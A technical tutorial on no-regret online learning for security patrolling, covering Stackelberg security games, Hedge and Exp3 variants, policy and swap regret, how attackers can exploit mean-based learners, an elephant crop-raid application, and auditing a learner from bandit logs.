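Hedge's regret bound still holds if the attacker knows the current probabilities, but low regret may then mean little. Security planners usually model such an attacker with a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker observes it before picking his best target.

Suppose one patrol guards two zones, and an attacker values a successful attack at 3 in zone A and 1 in zone B, and gets nothing if the patrol catches him. He attacks A if the patrol goes there with probability below 0.75, and B if the probability is higher. A patrol that goes to A with probability 0.74 therefore catches him 74% of the time, while one that always stays in the same zone never catches him, because he attacks the other.

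Hedge does not find this strategy. Each attack on A raises the probability of guarding A until it passes 0.75. The attacker then switches to B, which pushes the probability back down, and the attacks alternate from then on. The patrol stops about 75% of the attacks on A and 25% of those on B, or half overall. Hedge's regret is close to zero because a patrol that always stayed in one zone, whether A or B, would also have stopped half of the attacks in this sequence. But Hedge stops only about 5,000 attacks in 10,000 rounds, while guarding A with a fixed probability of 0.74 would have stopped about 7,400.

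Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, therefore compare the defender with a stricter benchmark, the best fixed mixed strategy, judged against the attacks each attacker would have made in response to it. Attackers of several types arrive in an order that an adversary fixes in advance. The defender knows the list of types and what each type wants, but not which type will come next.

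Suppose a second type of attacker values the two zones equally and so attacks whichever zone the patrol visits less. Two mixed strategies are then worth considering.

| Probability of patrolling A | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Attacks A, caught 74% of the time | Attacks B, caught 26% of the time |
| 0.49 | Attacks A, caught 49% of the time | Attacks A, caught 49% of the time |

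The first strategy is better if the first type makes up roughly half the attackers or more, and the second is better otherwise. The defender has to learn which case applies.

This reduction to a short list works in general, even though there are infinitely many mixed strategies and the payoff can jump when an attacker changes target. The argument has four steps.

1. For each attacker type and each target, the mixed strategies that lead that type to attack that target form a convex region with flat sides.
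2. Overlaying the regions for all the types divides the mixed strategies into cells. Within a cell, no type changes its target.
3. With the targets fixed, the defender's payoff is linear in the patrol probabilities, and so is the total over any sequence of attackers.
4. A linear function on a flat-sided region is highest at a corner, so the defender needs to consider only the corners of the cells.

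At a corner, some attacker is usually indifferent between two targets and may choose the one that is worse for the defender. Balcan and colleagues therefore move the point a small distance ε into the cell where necessary, and the defender loses at most 2εT in total from this change. In the example, this means using 0.74 instead of the corner at 0.75.

Each adjusted corner becomes an action for a no-regret rule such as Hedge. In this model, full information means the defender learns the attacker's type after each round and can work out how that type would have responded to every strategy on the list. With full information, the regret grows like √T.

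In each round, the defender randomly draws a mixed strategy from the list, which the attacker sees, and then draws the actual patrol from that strategy. Combining the two draws into a single set of probabilities would change what the attacker sees, and could change which target he attacks. Because the attacker responds to the probabilities he sees, each round must last long enough for him to learn them. If that takes a week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years.

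### Avoiding the list of corners

The number of corners can be very large. For 8 zones, one patrol and 3 attacker types, an upper limit is about 8.8 billion. Even with that many, Hedge's regret bound over 10,000 rounds would be only 677 for payoffs between −1 and 1. The practical problem is computing and storing billions of weights. Balcan and colleagues set this problem aside and studied only how much information a defender needs.

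*Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) avoids the list by following the perturbed leader. The program stores only how often each attacker type has appeared, adds noise to those frequencies, and uses an integer-programming solver to find the best mixed strategy against the noisy frequencies. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret is at most 2√(8JT), where J is the number of attacker types. This bound does not depend on the number of zones. With 3 types, it is 980 over 10,000 rounds and 71 over a year of weekly rounds. The largest possible regret over that year is 104, so the guarantee is useful only to a defender who can play many rounds.

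In simulations with 6 targets and 6 types, this method had lower regret than the older one, which lists the corners. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the older method ran with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which may not have suited it. The saving in computing time is clearer, since the new method took about 600 seconds with 45 targets and 45 types, where listing the corners would be infeasible.

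### When the defender sees only the target

Often the defender knows which target an attacker hit but not which type of attacker he was. In the two-zone example, both types attack A when the patrol probability is 0.49, but they attack different zones when it is 0.74, so the defender sometimes has to use 0.74 just to find out which type is attacking.

With many types, there may be no mixed strategy that separates them all. Balcan and colleagues use the fact that a strategy's payoff over a period depends only on how often each type appeared, so with k types there are only k unknown frequencies. When the defender uses a given strategy and watches one target, the chance of an attack there is the combined frequency of the types that would choose it. At most k such tests are enough to work out the payoff of every strategy on the list. Balcan and colleagues choose the tests so that every other combined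 frequency is a sum of the tested ones with coefficients between −1 and 1, which keeps errors in the tests from growing too much. Awerbuch and Kleinberg introduced this kind of set and called it a barycentric spanner.

The algorithm divides the game's T rounds into Z blocks, runs each test once at a random time in every block, and updates the learner at the end of the block. Ignoring constants, the tests add Z to the regret. The learner makes Z updates that each stand for T/Z rounds, so it adds (T/Z)√Z = T/√Z. The two amounts are equal when Z is T^(2/3), and the total regret is then also of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, this gives about 460 blocks of 22 rounds.

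The learner in this scheme uses only the tests, so it learns nothing from most rounds. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) give a method that uses every round and achieves √T regret. Their model is also more general. Several attackers may act at once, and each may hit several targets. They call the number of targets an attacker hits the attacker's intensity. The defender sees only how many attacks each target received.

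1. List the corner strategies, as before.
2. For each strategy, calculate the payoff against every type at every intensity. With 3 types and intensities of 1 or 2, that is a table of 6 numbers.
3. Choose a small basis of strategies, here at most 6, whose tables combine to give every other table, again with coefficients between −1 and 1.
4. In each round, draw a strategy by exponential weights, except that a share γ of the draws comes uniformly from the basis.
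5. Use the observed total payoff to estimate the loss of every strategy on the list, then update all the weights.

The estimate in step 5 extends the one in Exp3. Let c(w) be the list of coefficients that builds strategy w's table from the basis, and let S be the average of c(w)c(w)ᵀ under the current draw probabilities. If the defender plays w and takes a loss ℓ, the estimated loss of any strategy v is

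c(v)ᵀ S⁻¹ c(w) ℓ.

The formula's estimate, averaged over the random draw of w, equals the true loss of v. If no strategy could be built from the others, S would have the draw probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula would give exactly Exp3's estimates.

For C attackers per round, intensities up to F, a basis of d strategies and a list of V strategies, the best version has a regret of at most 4CF√(dT ln V) over T rounds. With 8 zones, 3 types and one attacker who hits one target, the bound is about 3,300 over 10,000 rounds, out of a possible 20,000. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than order √T, even if it sees the attackers' types and intensities after each round. Regret bounds for related models, published in 2023 and 2025, were already within logarithmic factors of √T, so the main advances are removing those factors and allowing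 intensities to change.

The method requires the defender to know a great deal:

- the defender's own payoffs and those of every attacker type
- the maximum number of attackers and the maximum intensity
- that attackers always choose their best targets, and that the sequence of attackers doesn't depend on the defender's choices.

It also assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender, which is risky at a corner. In the two-zone example, the defender would patrol A with probability exactly 0.75 and count on the first type attacking A. If he attacks B instead, the patrol catches him only 25% of the time. A real defender should choose a point slightly away from the corner, as Balcan and colleagues do.

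The algorithm must still store the whole list of corners, so the figure of 8.8 billion applies to it too. The simulation of this version had only two targets and two attacker types. The mix of attackers changed every 250 rounds, but the best strategy stayed the same, so the test was fairly easy.

All these methods also need a complete list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, in some games the defender's regret must grow in proportion to T, even if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack. FPL-UE doesn't need such a list, but its regret is measured only against the attacks that happened.

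### Starting from an expert's model

Xu, Guo, Chen and their colleagues all tested their learners in computer simulations. The systems that security agencies have fielded, ARMOR at Los Angeles airport, IRIS for the US air marshals and PROTECT for the Coast Guard, instead compute randomized schedules from models built mostly on expert opinion. Klíma and colleagues point out that this approach suits terrorism, where attacks are too rare to learn from. Border crossings and network intrusions happen often enough for learning to help, but a learner that starts with no prior knowledge does badly at first.

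Their simulations combine the two approaches. As in the 2014 border-patrol study, one patrol covers a border with 8 zones. A game lasts 1,000 rounds, which they equate with about three years of daily patrols. The attacker again reacts to past patrol frequencies, but now always crosses at the zone that looks best to him. The defender computes an equilibrium strategy from estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how much the attacker values each zone.

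Accurate estimates matter a great deal. With exact values, the equilibrium strategy worked very well, even after the attacker had learned it. With errors of up to 0.15, it ended up worse than choosing zones at random. Klíma and colleagues used errors of up to 0.1 for their main tests and tried four ways of adding Exp3:

- **COMB1** starts Exp3 with the total rewards that each zone would have produced if the attacker had played the equilibrium for some time.
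- **COMB2** plays the equilibrium strategy with 10% random exploration, then switches permanently to Exp3 once Exp3's estimated reward is higher.
- **COMB3** can switch back and forth between the two.
- **COMB4** chooses among Exp3 and three equilibrium strategies, each based on a slightly different estimate of the attacker's values.

COMB4 did best. COMB2, COMB3 and COMB4 all beat both Exp3 and the inaccurate equilibrium for about the first 500 rounds, then performed much like Exp3. COMB1 was only slightly better than Exp3. When the attacker's values changed every 200 rounds, the equilibrium strategies became useless after the first change, while the combined methods recovered within 200 rounds. In longer games of 10,000 rounds, all the learners soon reached the same catch rate, and only the equilibrium with exact values did better.

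With 20 zones, the expert model's usefulness depended on the number of patrols. With two patrols, COMB-EXP-1 caught almost twice as many attackers as the inaccurate equilibrium, and none of the combined methods beat COMB-EXP-1. With eight patrols, small errors in the model mattered much less, and the inaccurate equilibrium did better than COMB-EXP-1. COMB4 came close to the exact equilibrium.

COMB3 and COMB4 always use whichever strategy has the highest estimated reward so far. This is follow the leader applied to whole strategies, so an attacker who understood it could try to trigger switches at bad moments. Treating the strategies as actions and choosing among them with Hedge or Exp3 would be safer.

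### Guarding farms from elephants

*Online Learning of Strategic Defense against Ecological Adversaries under Partial Observability* (Purathekandy and Subramani, 2026) applies FPL-UE's approach to elephants that raid crops in southern India. Elephants remember where they met guards and avoid those places, but nobody has a reliable model of how they choose where to enter. The simulation divides the boundary between forest and farmland into 57 segments and gives the defender 3 to 8 guards. It runs for 100 rounds, each representing ten days of elephant movement in a model calibrated with data from the region.

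Guards report the elephants they turn back. For the unguarded segments, the defender sees only the total crop damage, not where the elephants came in. The new algorithm, HERDS, divides this damage equally among the unguarded segments. It also sends some guards to explore and the rest to protect the segments that look most valuable. The share of guards who explore is the last round's damage divided by the largest damage in any round so far, so a bad round leads to more exploration in the next.

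Purathekandy and Subramani tested HERDS against elephants with no memory and elephants that learned where the guards were. Against the elephants that learned, six guards using HERDS cut the average crop loss to 350 kg, from 650 kg under a fixed schedule, and did about 30% better than FPL-UE. They report that HERDS had 15–45% less regret than FPL-UE, though the reductions in their detailed results range from 14% to 76%.

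Part of this advantage may come from the cap M on FPL-UE's repeated selections, which was 3, 8 or 15 in these tests. With 5 guards and one raid per round, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives a cap of about 1,600. With a cap of 15, FPL-UE underestimates the reward of any segment guarded in far fewer than one round in 15, and many of the 57 segments may be guarded that rarely.

The theoretical guarantee is also doubtful. Purathekandy and Subramani say that regret grows more slowly than T if the exploring share stays below some constant. But their bound includes the number of guards times the sum of the exploring shares over all rounds, and that sum grows in proportion to T unless crop damage eventually becomes very small compared with its worst level.

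The researchers consider field experiments infeasible because of the danger to people and elephants. Even in the simulation, HERDS took 40 to 50 rounds to get close to its best performance. At ten days per round, farmers would wait 13 to 16 months to reach that point.

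## Attackers who adapt and conditions that change

Regret compares the defender's losses with those from always patrolling one zone against the attacks that actually occurred. This comparison can be badly misleading if a different patrol would have changed the attacker's behaviour.

Suppose the defender has two posts, the gate and the yard. A patrol at the gate is visible from the road and keeps intruders away for the next hour. Nobody outside can see a patrol in the yard, but in any given hour it prevents slightly more damage than a patrol at the gate would.

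| Patrol in the previous hour | Loss in the yard now | Loss at the gate now |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate | 0 | 0.1 |
| In the yard | 0.9 | 1 |

The yard is better by 0.1 every hour, so Hedge moves the patrol there. With its usual rate for two actions, it loses about 8,760 over 10,000 hours. Its regret is only 29, because a patrol that always stayed in the yard would have lost nearly as much on the same sequence of losses. A patrol that always stayed at the gate would have lost 1,000. Ordinary regret doesn't show this, because it counts intruders who came only because the gate was empty as part of the gate's loss.

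### Policy regret

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that a learner facing an adaptive adversary can lower its regret either by finding good actions or by provoking the adversary into making every alternative equally bad.

Their replacement, policy regret, lets the adversary react to the alternative as well. Write ℓ_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the loss in round t after the actions a_1 to a_t. The policy regret is

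E[Σ_t ℓ_t(A_1, …, A_t)] − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a, …, a),

whereas ordinary regret uses ℓ_t(A_1, …, A_{t−1}, a) in the second sum. Against an oblivious adversary the two are the same. In the example, Hedge's policy regret is about 7,760.

The two measures can also conflict. A patrol that always stays at the gate has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 1,000, because the yard would have been 0.1 better in each hour of that quiet year. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret.

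No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. The proof uses an attacker who picks one zone in advance. If the first patrol goes there, the loss in every later round is 1 in all zones, and otherwise it is 0. A defender who starts with equal probabilities for 8 zones has a one-in-eight chance of losing every round after the first, so the expected loss over about 10,000 rounds is about 1,250. Starting in any other zone and staying there would have led to no loss. The ordinary regret is still zero, because all zones have the same loss in any given round.

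Exp3 also fails against a less contrived opponent. Suppose the attacker runs a copy of the defender's program and sets each zone's loss equal to the probability that the copy assigns to patrolling it, as if intruders avoided the zones the program chooses most often. Exp3's probabilities then approach 1/8 each, and it loses about 1/8 per round. If the patrol always went to zone 3 instead, the copy would shift its probability to other zones, and the losses in zone 3 would fade.

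Low policy regret is possible if the attacker's memory is limited. An adversary has memory m if the loss in a round depends only on the current action and the m before it. The intruders at the gate have a memory of 1. Arora and colleagues wrap an ordinary bandit algorithm in batches:

1. Divide the rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each batch, let the algorithm draw one action, and play it for the whole batch.
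3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss of the batch as if it were the result of a single round.

With 7-hour batches, the average loss is at most 0.23 for a batch at the gate and at least 0.77 for a batch in the yard, regardless of what came before. The losses the algorithm receives now show that the gate is better.

If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

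τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term counts each batch's regret τ times. The second allows for the m rounds at the start of each batch in which the attacker is still reacting to the previous action, and the third for an incomplete batch at the end. For Exp3, the best batch length τ grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret like T^(2/3). With 8 zones, 10,000 rounds and a memory of 1, the best τ is 7 and the bound is about 4,290. For an attacker who remembers a full day, the bound exceeds 10,000, the number of rounds, but over a million rounds it falls to 0.27 per round.

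Cameras do not help here and can make the defender's choices worse. During a batch in the yard, they show that a patrol at the gate would have had a loss of 1 in each hour, because the gate was empty the hour before. Giving Hedge those losses would repeat the original mistake, so the defender should use only the average loss of the post actually patrolled.

### The value of the game as a guarantee

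When the loss in each round depends only on that round's two moves, ordinary regret gives a guarantee that holds however the attacker reacts. Let M(a, b) be the defender's loss when the defender chooses a and the attacker chooses b. Let v be the smallest expected loss per round that a fixed mixed strategy can guarantee against every attack, and let p* be a strategy that achieves it.

1. Let b_1, …, b_T be the attacker's moves, however he chose them. By the definition of regret, the defender's total loss is min_a Σ_t M(a, b_t) + R_T.
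2. The minimum over single actions is no larger than their average weighted by p*, which is Σ_t Σ_a p*(a) M(a, b_t).
3. Against any single move b_t, p* has an expected loss of at most v, so this average is at most vT.
4. The defender's loss per round is therefore at most v + R_T/T.

The replayed sequence does no harm, because step 3 holds for every move the attacker could make.

Suppose the defender loses 3 from a successful attack in zone A and 1 from a successful attack in zone B. Patrolling A with probability 0.75 limits the expected loss to 0.75 per round, whichever zone the attacker picks, so v is 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds, a defender using Hedge has an expected loss of at most 7,500 plus a regret of 177, even without knowing in advance which zone is worth more. A defender who chose by coin toss would have an expected loss of 15,000 if every attack were on A. With bandit feedback, a defender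 using the loss-based Exp3 loses at most about 8,000 on average. Auer and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the player knows only the number of its own actions and the range of the payoffs, and the opponent may have any number of actions.

The derivation uses only the defender's losses. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the defender cannot guarantee anything better than v. In other games, the defender may be able to do better. In the earlier Stackelberg example, Hedge achieved exactly v by stopping half the attacks, but committing to a mixed strategy stopped 74%.

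The guarantee doesn't cover the gate and the yard, where the loss also depends on the previous patrol.

### Average patrols and tonight's patrol

If both sides of a zero-sum game use no-regret rules, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium. Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the two players' probabilities over all rounds. The defender's loss per round is at most min_a M(a, q̄) plus its own regret per round. It is also at least max_b M(p̄, b) minus the attacker's regret per round. Together these give

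max_b M(p̄, b) − min_a M(a, q̄) ≤ (sum of the two regrets)/T.

The value v always lies between the two terms on the left. If both players run Hedge with 8 actions for 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.02, so the average patrol schedule is within 0.02 of the best possible guarantee.

The probabilities in a particular round need not settle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that when the weights in such rules change continuously, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, study play in separate rounds. They prove that when the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the update moves the players away from it and towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero, even if the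 players use different or decreasing learning rates.

For example, take two equally valuable zones and an intruder who succeeds if he avoids the patrol. In equilibrium, both players choose each zone 50% of the time. Suppose both run Hedge with η = 0.0235, and the defender starts with a 55% probability of patrolling zone A. That probability then swings between about 45% and 55%, completing a cycle every 530 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it swings between roughly 40% and 60%, although its average stays close to 50%. An outsider who knows the current point in the cycle can attack the zone less likely to be patrolled. A defender who wants a schedule to publish or keep should therefore use the average probabilities rather than the latest ones, but only if the opponent was also learning.

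Outside zero-sum games, the guarantee for average play is weaker. Hartline explains that the joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have gained by committing to a single action in advance. The players' moves may still depend heavily on each other.

### Learning the table of payoffs

Exp3 does not use any information about what the attacker did. A defender who finds a cut fence in zone 5 after patrolling zone 2 knows the attacker's move as well as their own result, and could build a table of results for each pair of moves. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) compares Exp3 with methods that do this.

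One version of UCB keeps an average payoff for every pair of moves and adds a bonus that shrinks as the pair is played more often. It then plays the equilibrium strategy for the resulting table of optimistic payoffs. K-learning uses a Bayesian estimate that is also deliberately optimistic.

UCB and K-learning both clearly beat Exp3 head to head in noisy games of rock-paper-scissors lasting 1,000 rounds. Each also approached the equilibrium when it played a copy of itself, while two copies of Exp3 oscillated around it. However, Exp3 slowly approached the equilibrium against an opponent who knew its probabilities and always chose the best response.

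A second test used random games in which the learner had 10 actions and the opponent 5. In one version, the opponent ignored the learner and changed its mixed strategy every 50 rounds. In the other, the opponent knew the payoffs and the learner's current probabilities, and chose the best response.

| Method | Mean reward, changing opponent | Negative rewards | Mean reward, best-responding opponent | Negative rewards |
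|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| UCB on the table | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Ordinary UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

Exp3 earned more than the two table methods against the changing opponent because it adapts to exploit the opponent's current play. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses scissors 60% of the time, Exp3 moves towards always playing rock, while the table methods keep playing all three moves equally. Exp3 then does worse when the opponent changes. Against the best-responding opponent, K-learning did much better than the other two, but UCB had almost as many negative rewards as Exp3.

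The last row shows that an opponent who can predict ordinary UCB's choices wins every round, which supports the earlier doubt about UCB's success in the 2014 border-patrol simulation.

Exp3 has stronger proven guarantees. For an 8-by-8 game and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 577 for the loss-based Exp3 and about 7,720 for UCB on the table, which has 64 entries to learn. The table methods do better in the experiments because random games are easier than the worst case and because those methods use more information. They suit a defender who sees where each attack came and whose payoffs stay the same. If the payoffs change, the table becomes out of date, but Exp3's guarantee still holds.

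### How an attacker can exploit the rule

An attacker who knows the defender's learning rule can choose moves for their effect on the defender's later behaviour. In a zero-sum game, the value guarantee limits the attacker's extra gain to the defender's regret. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a penalty kicker facing a goalkeeper who learns from past kicks. By alternating sides, the kicker can profit each time the goalkeeper adjusts. The paper shows that, under suitable conditions, such gains grow like √T. Random errors in the learner's records do not remove them, even if the attacker never sees those errors. For two zones and 10,000 rounds, the extra gain cannot exceed 59, so a defender in a truly zero-sum game need not worry much.

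In other games, the gain can grow in proportion to T. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, construct one in which the learner has three actions. In the version below, which uses round numbers, each cell lists the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second.

| Attacker's move | Defender plays Left | Defender plays Mid | Defender plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
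| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If an attacker commits to one mixed strategy and the defender chooses the best reply, the attacker can average at most 0, his Stackelberg value. He can do much better by playing Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000.

1. During the first half, Left builds up a total of 500 for the defender, Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −5,000.
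2. When the attacker switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so Right takes the lead after 500 rounds.
3. Mid is now the best reply and earns 1 per round, but it needs the remaining 4,500 rounds to recover from its bad start. The defender plays Right throughout, and the attacker earns 2 per round.

The attacker would gain 9,000 against a learner that switched instantly. Hedge switches more gradually, and at its usual learning rate the attacker gains about 7,850. Hedge's regret is low because Mid and Right both finish with a total of 0 and Left finishes far below. The defender's total is also close to 0, so the defender loses less than the attacker gains. But playing Mid instead of Right after the switch would have earned the defender about 4,500.

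The trick works on any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total is well behind the best action's. Hedge, follow the perturbed leader and the usual forms of Exp3 are all mean-based. Deng and colleagues also prove that an attacker can get roughly his Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. He cannot exceed that value by an amount proportional to T if the game is zero-sum, the learner has only two actions, or the learner has low swap regret.

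### Swap regret

To compute swap regret, take each action in turn, look only at the rounds in which the learner played it, and find the replacement that would have done best in those rounds. Formally, it is

max_f Σ_t [ℓ_t(A_t) − ℓ_t(f(A_t))],

where f assigns a replacement to every action and may leave some unchanged. Ordinary regret allows only replacements that send every action to the same one. In the three-action game, replacing Right with Mid and keeping Left would have gained about 4,500, so the swap regret is large even though the ordinary regret is not.

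Low ordinary regret is enough when there are only two actions, A and B. Besides changing nothing, the only replacements are to always play A, always play B, or swap the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the first two replacements, so it is small if both of those are small.

Low swap regret limits exploitation because it makes each of the defender's actions a nearly best reply to the attacker's moves in the rounds in which it was played. For example, the frequencies of the attacker's moves in the rounds where the defender played Right form a mixed strategy. If Right is a best reply to that strategy, the attacker's average payoff in those rounds is at most his Stackelberg value, because he could have committed to the same strategy openly. The same holds for Left and Mid.

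Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour for turning an ordinary no-regret rule into one with low swap regret:

1. Run K copies of Hedge, one for each action. In every round, copy a recommends a distribution q_a.
2. Find probabilities p that satisfy p(b) = Σ_a p(a) q_a(b) for every action b.
3. Draw the action from p.
4. Give copy a the round's losses multiplied by p(a).

Step 2 makes drawing from p the same as choosing copy a with probability p(a) and following its recommendation. Copy a therefore learns from each round in proportion to how likely the defender was to play a. In the three-action game, the copy for Right gets hardly any data while the defender plays Left. When the defender moves to Right, most of this copy's data comes from rounds in which Mid would have been better, so it starts recommending Mid, and the attacker's plan fails.

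The total swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets. With suitably tuned copies, the bound is 2√(TK ln K), or 816 for 8 zones and 10,000 rounds, compared with 102 for Hedge's ordinary regret. The protection can also take a long time to become useful. Hartline gives a two-action game in which a mistake loses the defender only a small amount ε but gains the attacker 1. With ε = 0.1, if the defender's swap regret equals the two-action bound of 235, the attacker could still gain 0.24 per round, although the attacker's Stackelberg value is 0.

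Like ordinary regret, swap regret doesn't account for how an attacker who reacts to past patrols would have responded to different ones. A patrol that always stays in the yard has no swap regret, because replacing the yard with the gate on the recorded sequence would add 0.1 to the loss per hour.

### When the best zone changes

Sometimes an attacker moves for reasons unrelated to the patrol, perhaps because a road closed. Suppose one intruder comes each hour, through zone 2 for the first 5,000 hours and through zone 6 for the next 5,000. A patrol that always guards the same zone stops at most 5,000 intruders. Hedge stops nearly all of them in the first half and almost none in the second, because zone 6's total takes another 5,000 hours to catch up with zone 2's. Its regret is still within the bound, but a patrol that switched from zone 2 to zone 6 after 5,000 hours would have stopped all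 10,000 intruders.

A stricter benchmark is therefore the best sequence of zones with few switches. Let S be the number of stretches in which the zone stays the same, so one switch makes S = 2. Auer and colleagues give a version of Exp3 for this benchmark, called Exp3.S. It chooses actions and estimates rewards exactly as the 2002 version of Exp3 does, but adds a small equal share of the total weight to every action after each round:

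w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a) exp(γ r̂_t(a)/K) + (eα/K) Σ_b w_t(b).

Here α is usually 1/T. The added weight is only about 0.003% of the total for each of 8 zones in a game of 10,000 rounds, but it accumulates and keeps a neglected zone from falling too far behind. In the example, zone 6 has about 0.25% of the weight when the intruder moves there. Its weight must grow about 400-fold to match zone 2's, which takes roughly 440 rounds instead of 5,000.

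For a known limit on S, the recommended exploration parameter is

γ = √(K(S ln(KT) + e)/((e − 1)T)),

and the expected regret against any sequence with at most S stretches is at most 2.63√(KT(S ln(KT) + e)).

| Stretches, S | γ | Regret bound, 8 zones and 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2,780 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 3,730 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5,700 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 9,730 |
| 16 or more | | None |

A defender who can't guess S can use γ = √(K ln(KT)/T), which is 0.095 here. The general theorem for Exp3.S then gives a bound of 3,760 for two stretches and 6,610 for five. The corollary printed for this setting gives smaller figures, but it leaves out part of the theorem's last term.

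The proof treats each stretch as a separate short game. Within a stretch, the total weight grows roughly in line with the rewards received, as in the proof for Exp3. Because of the added share, the best zone in the new stretch starts with at least α/K of the total weight. Each stretch therefore adds about K ln(K/α)/γ to the regret bound, however badly that zone did before.

Exp3.S can also handle an attacker with a short memory. Arora and colleagues run it in batches and get a policy regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, measured against action sequences with a fixed number of switches.

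### Optimistic Hedge

Hedge can also respond faster if the next round's losses will resemble the last round's. Optimistic Hedge counts the latest loss twice, choosing each action with probability proportional to

exp(−η(L_t(a) + ℓ_t(a))),

where L_t(a) already includes ℓ_t(a). The second copy is a forecast of the coming loss, which the next update replaces with the real one.

This works well when every player uses the same rule, because their probabilities change slowly, so the forecasts are good. It also stops the outward drift in zero-sum games. In the earlier example, where the defender started with 55% in zone A, the swings halve over 10,000 rounds instead of doubling.

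With a constant rate, the regret of optimistic Hedge stays below a limit that does not depend on T if all players use it. But with three or more players, that limit can grow exponentially with the number of players and actions. In November 2026, Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, removed this weakness by adjusting the rate:

η_t = 1/√(β² + (R̂/Λ)²), with Λ = 16(1 + ln K).

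R̂ is the player's loss so far minus a smoothed version of the best action's loss, and β is a constant. When a player is doing much better than every fixed action, R̂ is strongly negative and the rate falls. Slowing that player down keeps the losses predictable for the others. The smoothing is necessary because, with ordinary regret in place of R̂, small probabilities left on bad actions would raise the regret and lower the rate, so those probabilities would not disappear. Ha and Luo prove that this can make regret grow in proportion to T.

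If all n players use the algorithm with β = 128√n, each player's regret is at most 5,120√n ln K, however long they play. For two players with 8 actions, this bound is about 15,060, which is more than the largest possible regret in 10,000 rounds. Ordinary Hedge's bound would take about 218 million rounds to grow that large, or nearly 25,000 years of hourly patrols. In simulated games, the new algorithm's regret stayed far below that of optimistic Hedge with a constant rate as the number of players or actions grew.

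A defender facing a hostile player cannot rely on the constant bound, because the attacker may use a different algorithm or behave unpredictably. Suppose he makes zone A bad in odd rounds and zone B bad in even rounds. Optimistic Hedge uses the last loss as its forecast, so it leans towards the zone that has just done well and is about to do badly. Over 10,000 rounds at η = 0.0235, its regret is 88, about three times ordinary Hedge's 29. Against arbitrary opponents, Ha and Luo guarantee regret of order √(T ln K), the same growth rate as ordinary Hedge. The constant bound is useful when one organisation controls all the players, for instance when a planner computes a patrol schedule by simulating a defender and an attacker playing each other.

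## Checking a running learner from its logs

With cameras in every zone, a defender can calculate Hedge's regret by adding up the recorded losses. Under bandit feedback, the log holds only one result per round. In the running example, 70,000 of the 80,000 results are missing, so the defender has to estimate how well the best fixed zone would have done.

### Estimating the regret

The estimates that Exp3 learns from also work for an audit. For each zone, take the rounds in which the patrol went there, divide each reward by the probability of that visit, and add up the results:

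Ĝ(a) = Σ r_t(a)/p_t(a), over the rounds with A_t = a.

The estimated regret is the largest of these eight totals minus the reward the patrol earned. Suppose the patrol earned 6,000 in total. It went to zone 5 with probability 0.05 in every round, visited it 500 times, and earned a reward of 1 on 340 of those visits. Zone 5's estimated total is 340/0.05 = 6,800, so the estimated regret against zone 5 is 800.

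Each zone's estimate is right on average, but the largest of the eight tends to be too high, because picking the largest favours estimates that are too high by chance. If every zone had a reward of 1 in every round and the patrol chose uniformly, the true regret would be 0, but the estimated regret would average about 400. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, also use a "self-normalised" estimate, which divides each zone's estimate by its average weight, where the weight is 1/p in rounds with a visit and 0 in the others. In this example it gives every zone exactly 10,000, the true total. They warn that it can fail badly when some of the probabilities are very small.

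The same log can be used to evaluate other schedules, such as alternating between zones 2 and 6, by counting only the rounds in which the patrol was where the schedule would have sent it, though this may leave little data. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives an example with 20 actions and 10% uniform exploration, in which a policy that agrees with the logged policy half the time and otherwise acts randomly has an effective sample of only 1% of the log.

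All these estimates treat the attacks as fixed. They don't show how an adaptive attacker would have responded to a different schedule, which policy regret takes into account.

### What to record

For each round, the log must include the zone drawn, the reward, and all eight probabilities used for the draw. The defender needs the probabilities of the other seven zones to work out the uncertainty, even though they don't enter that round's estimates. Logging the random seed and the program's version number lets the defender replay the draw later.

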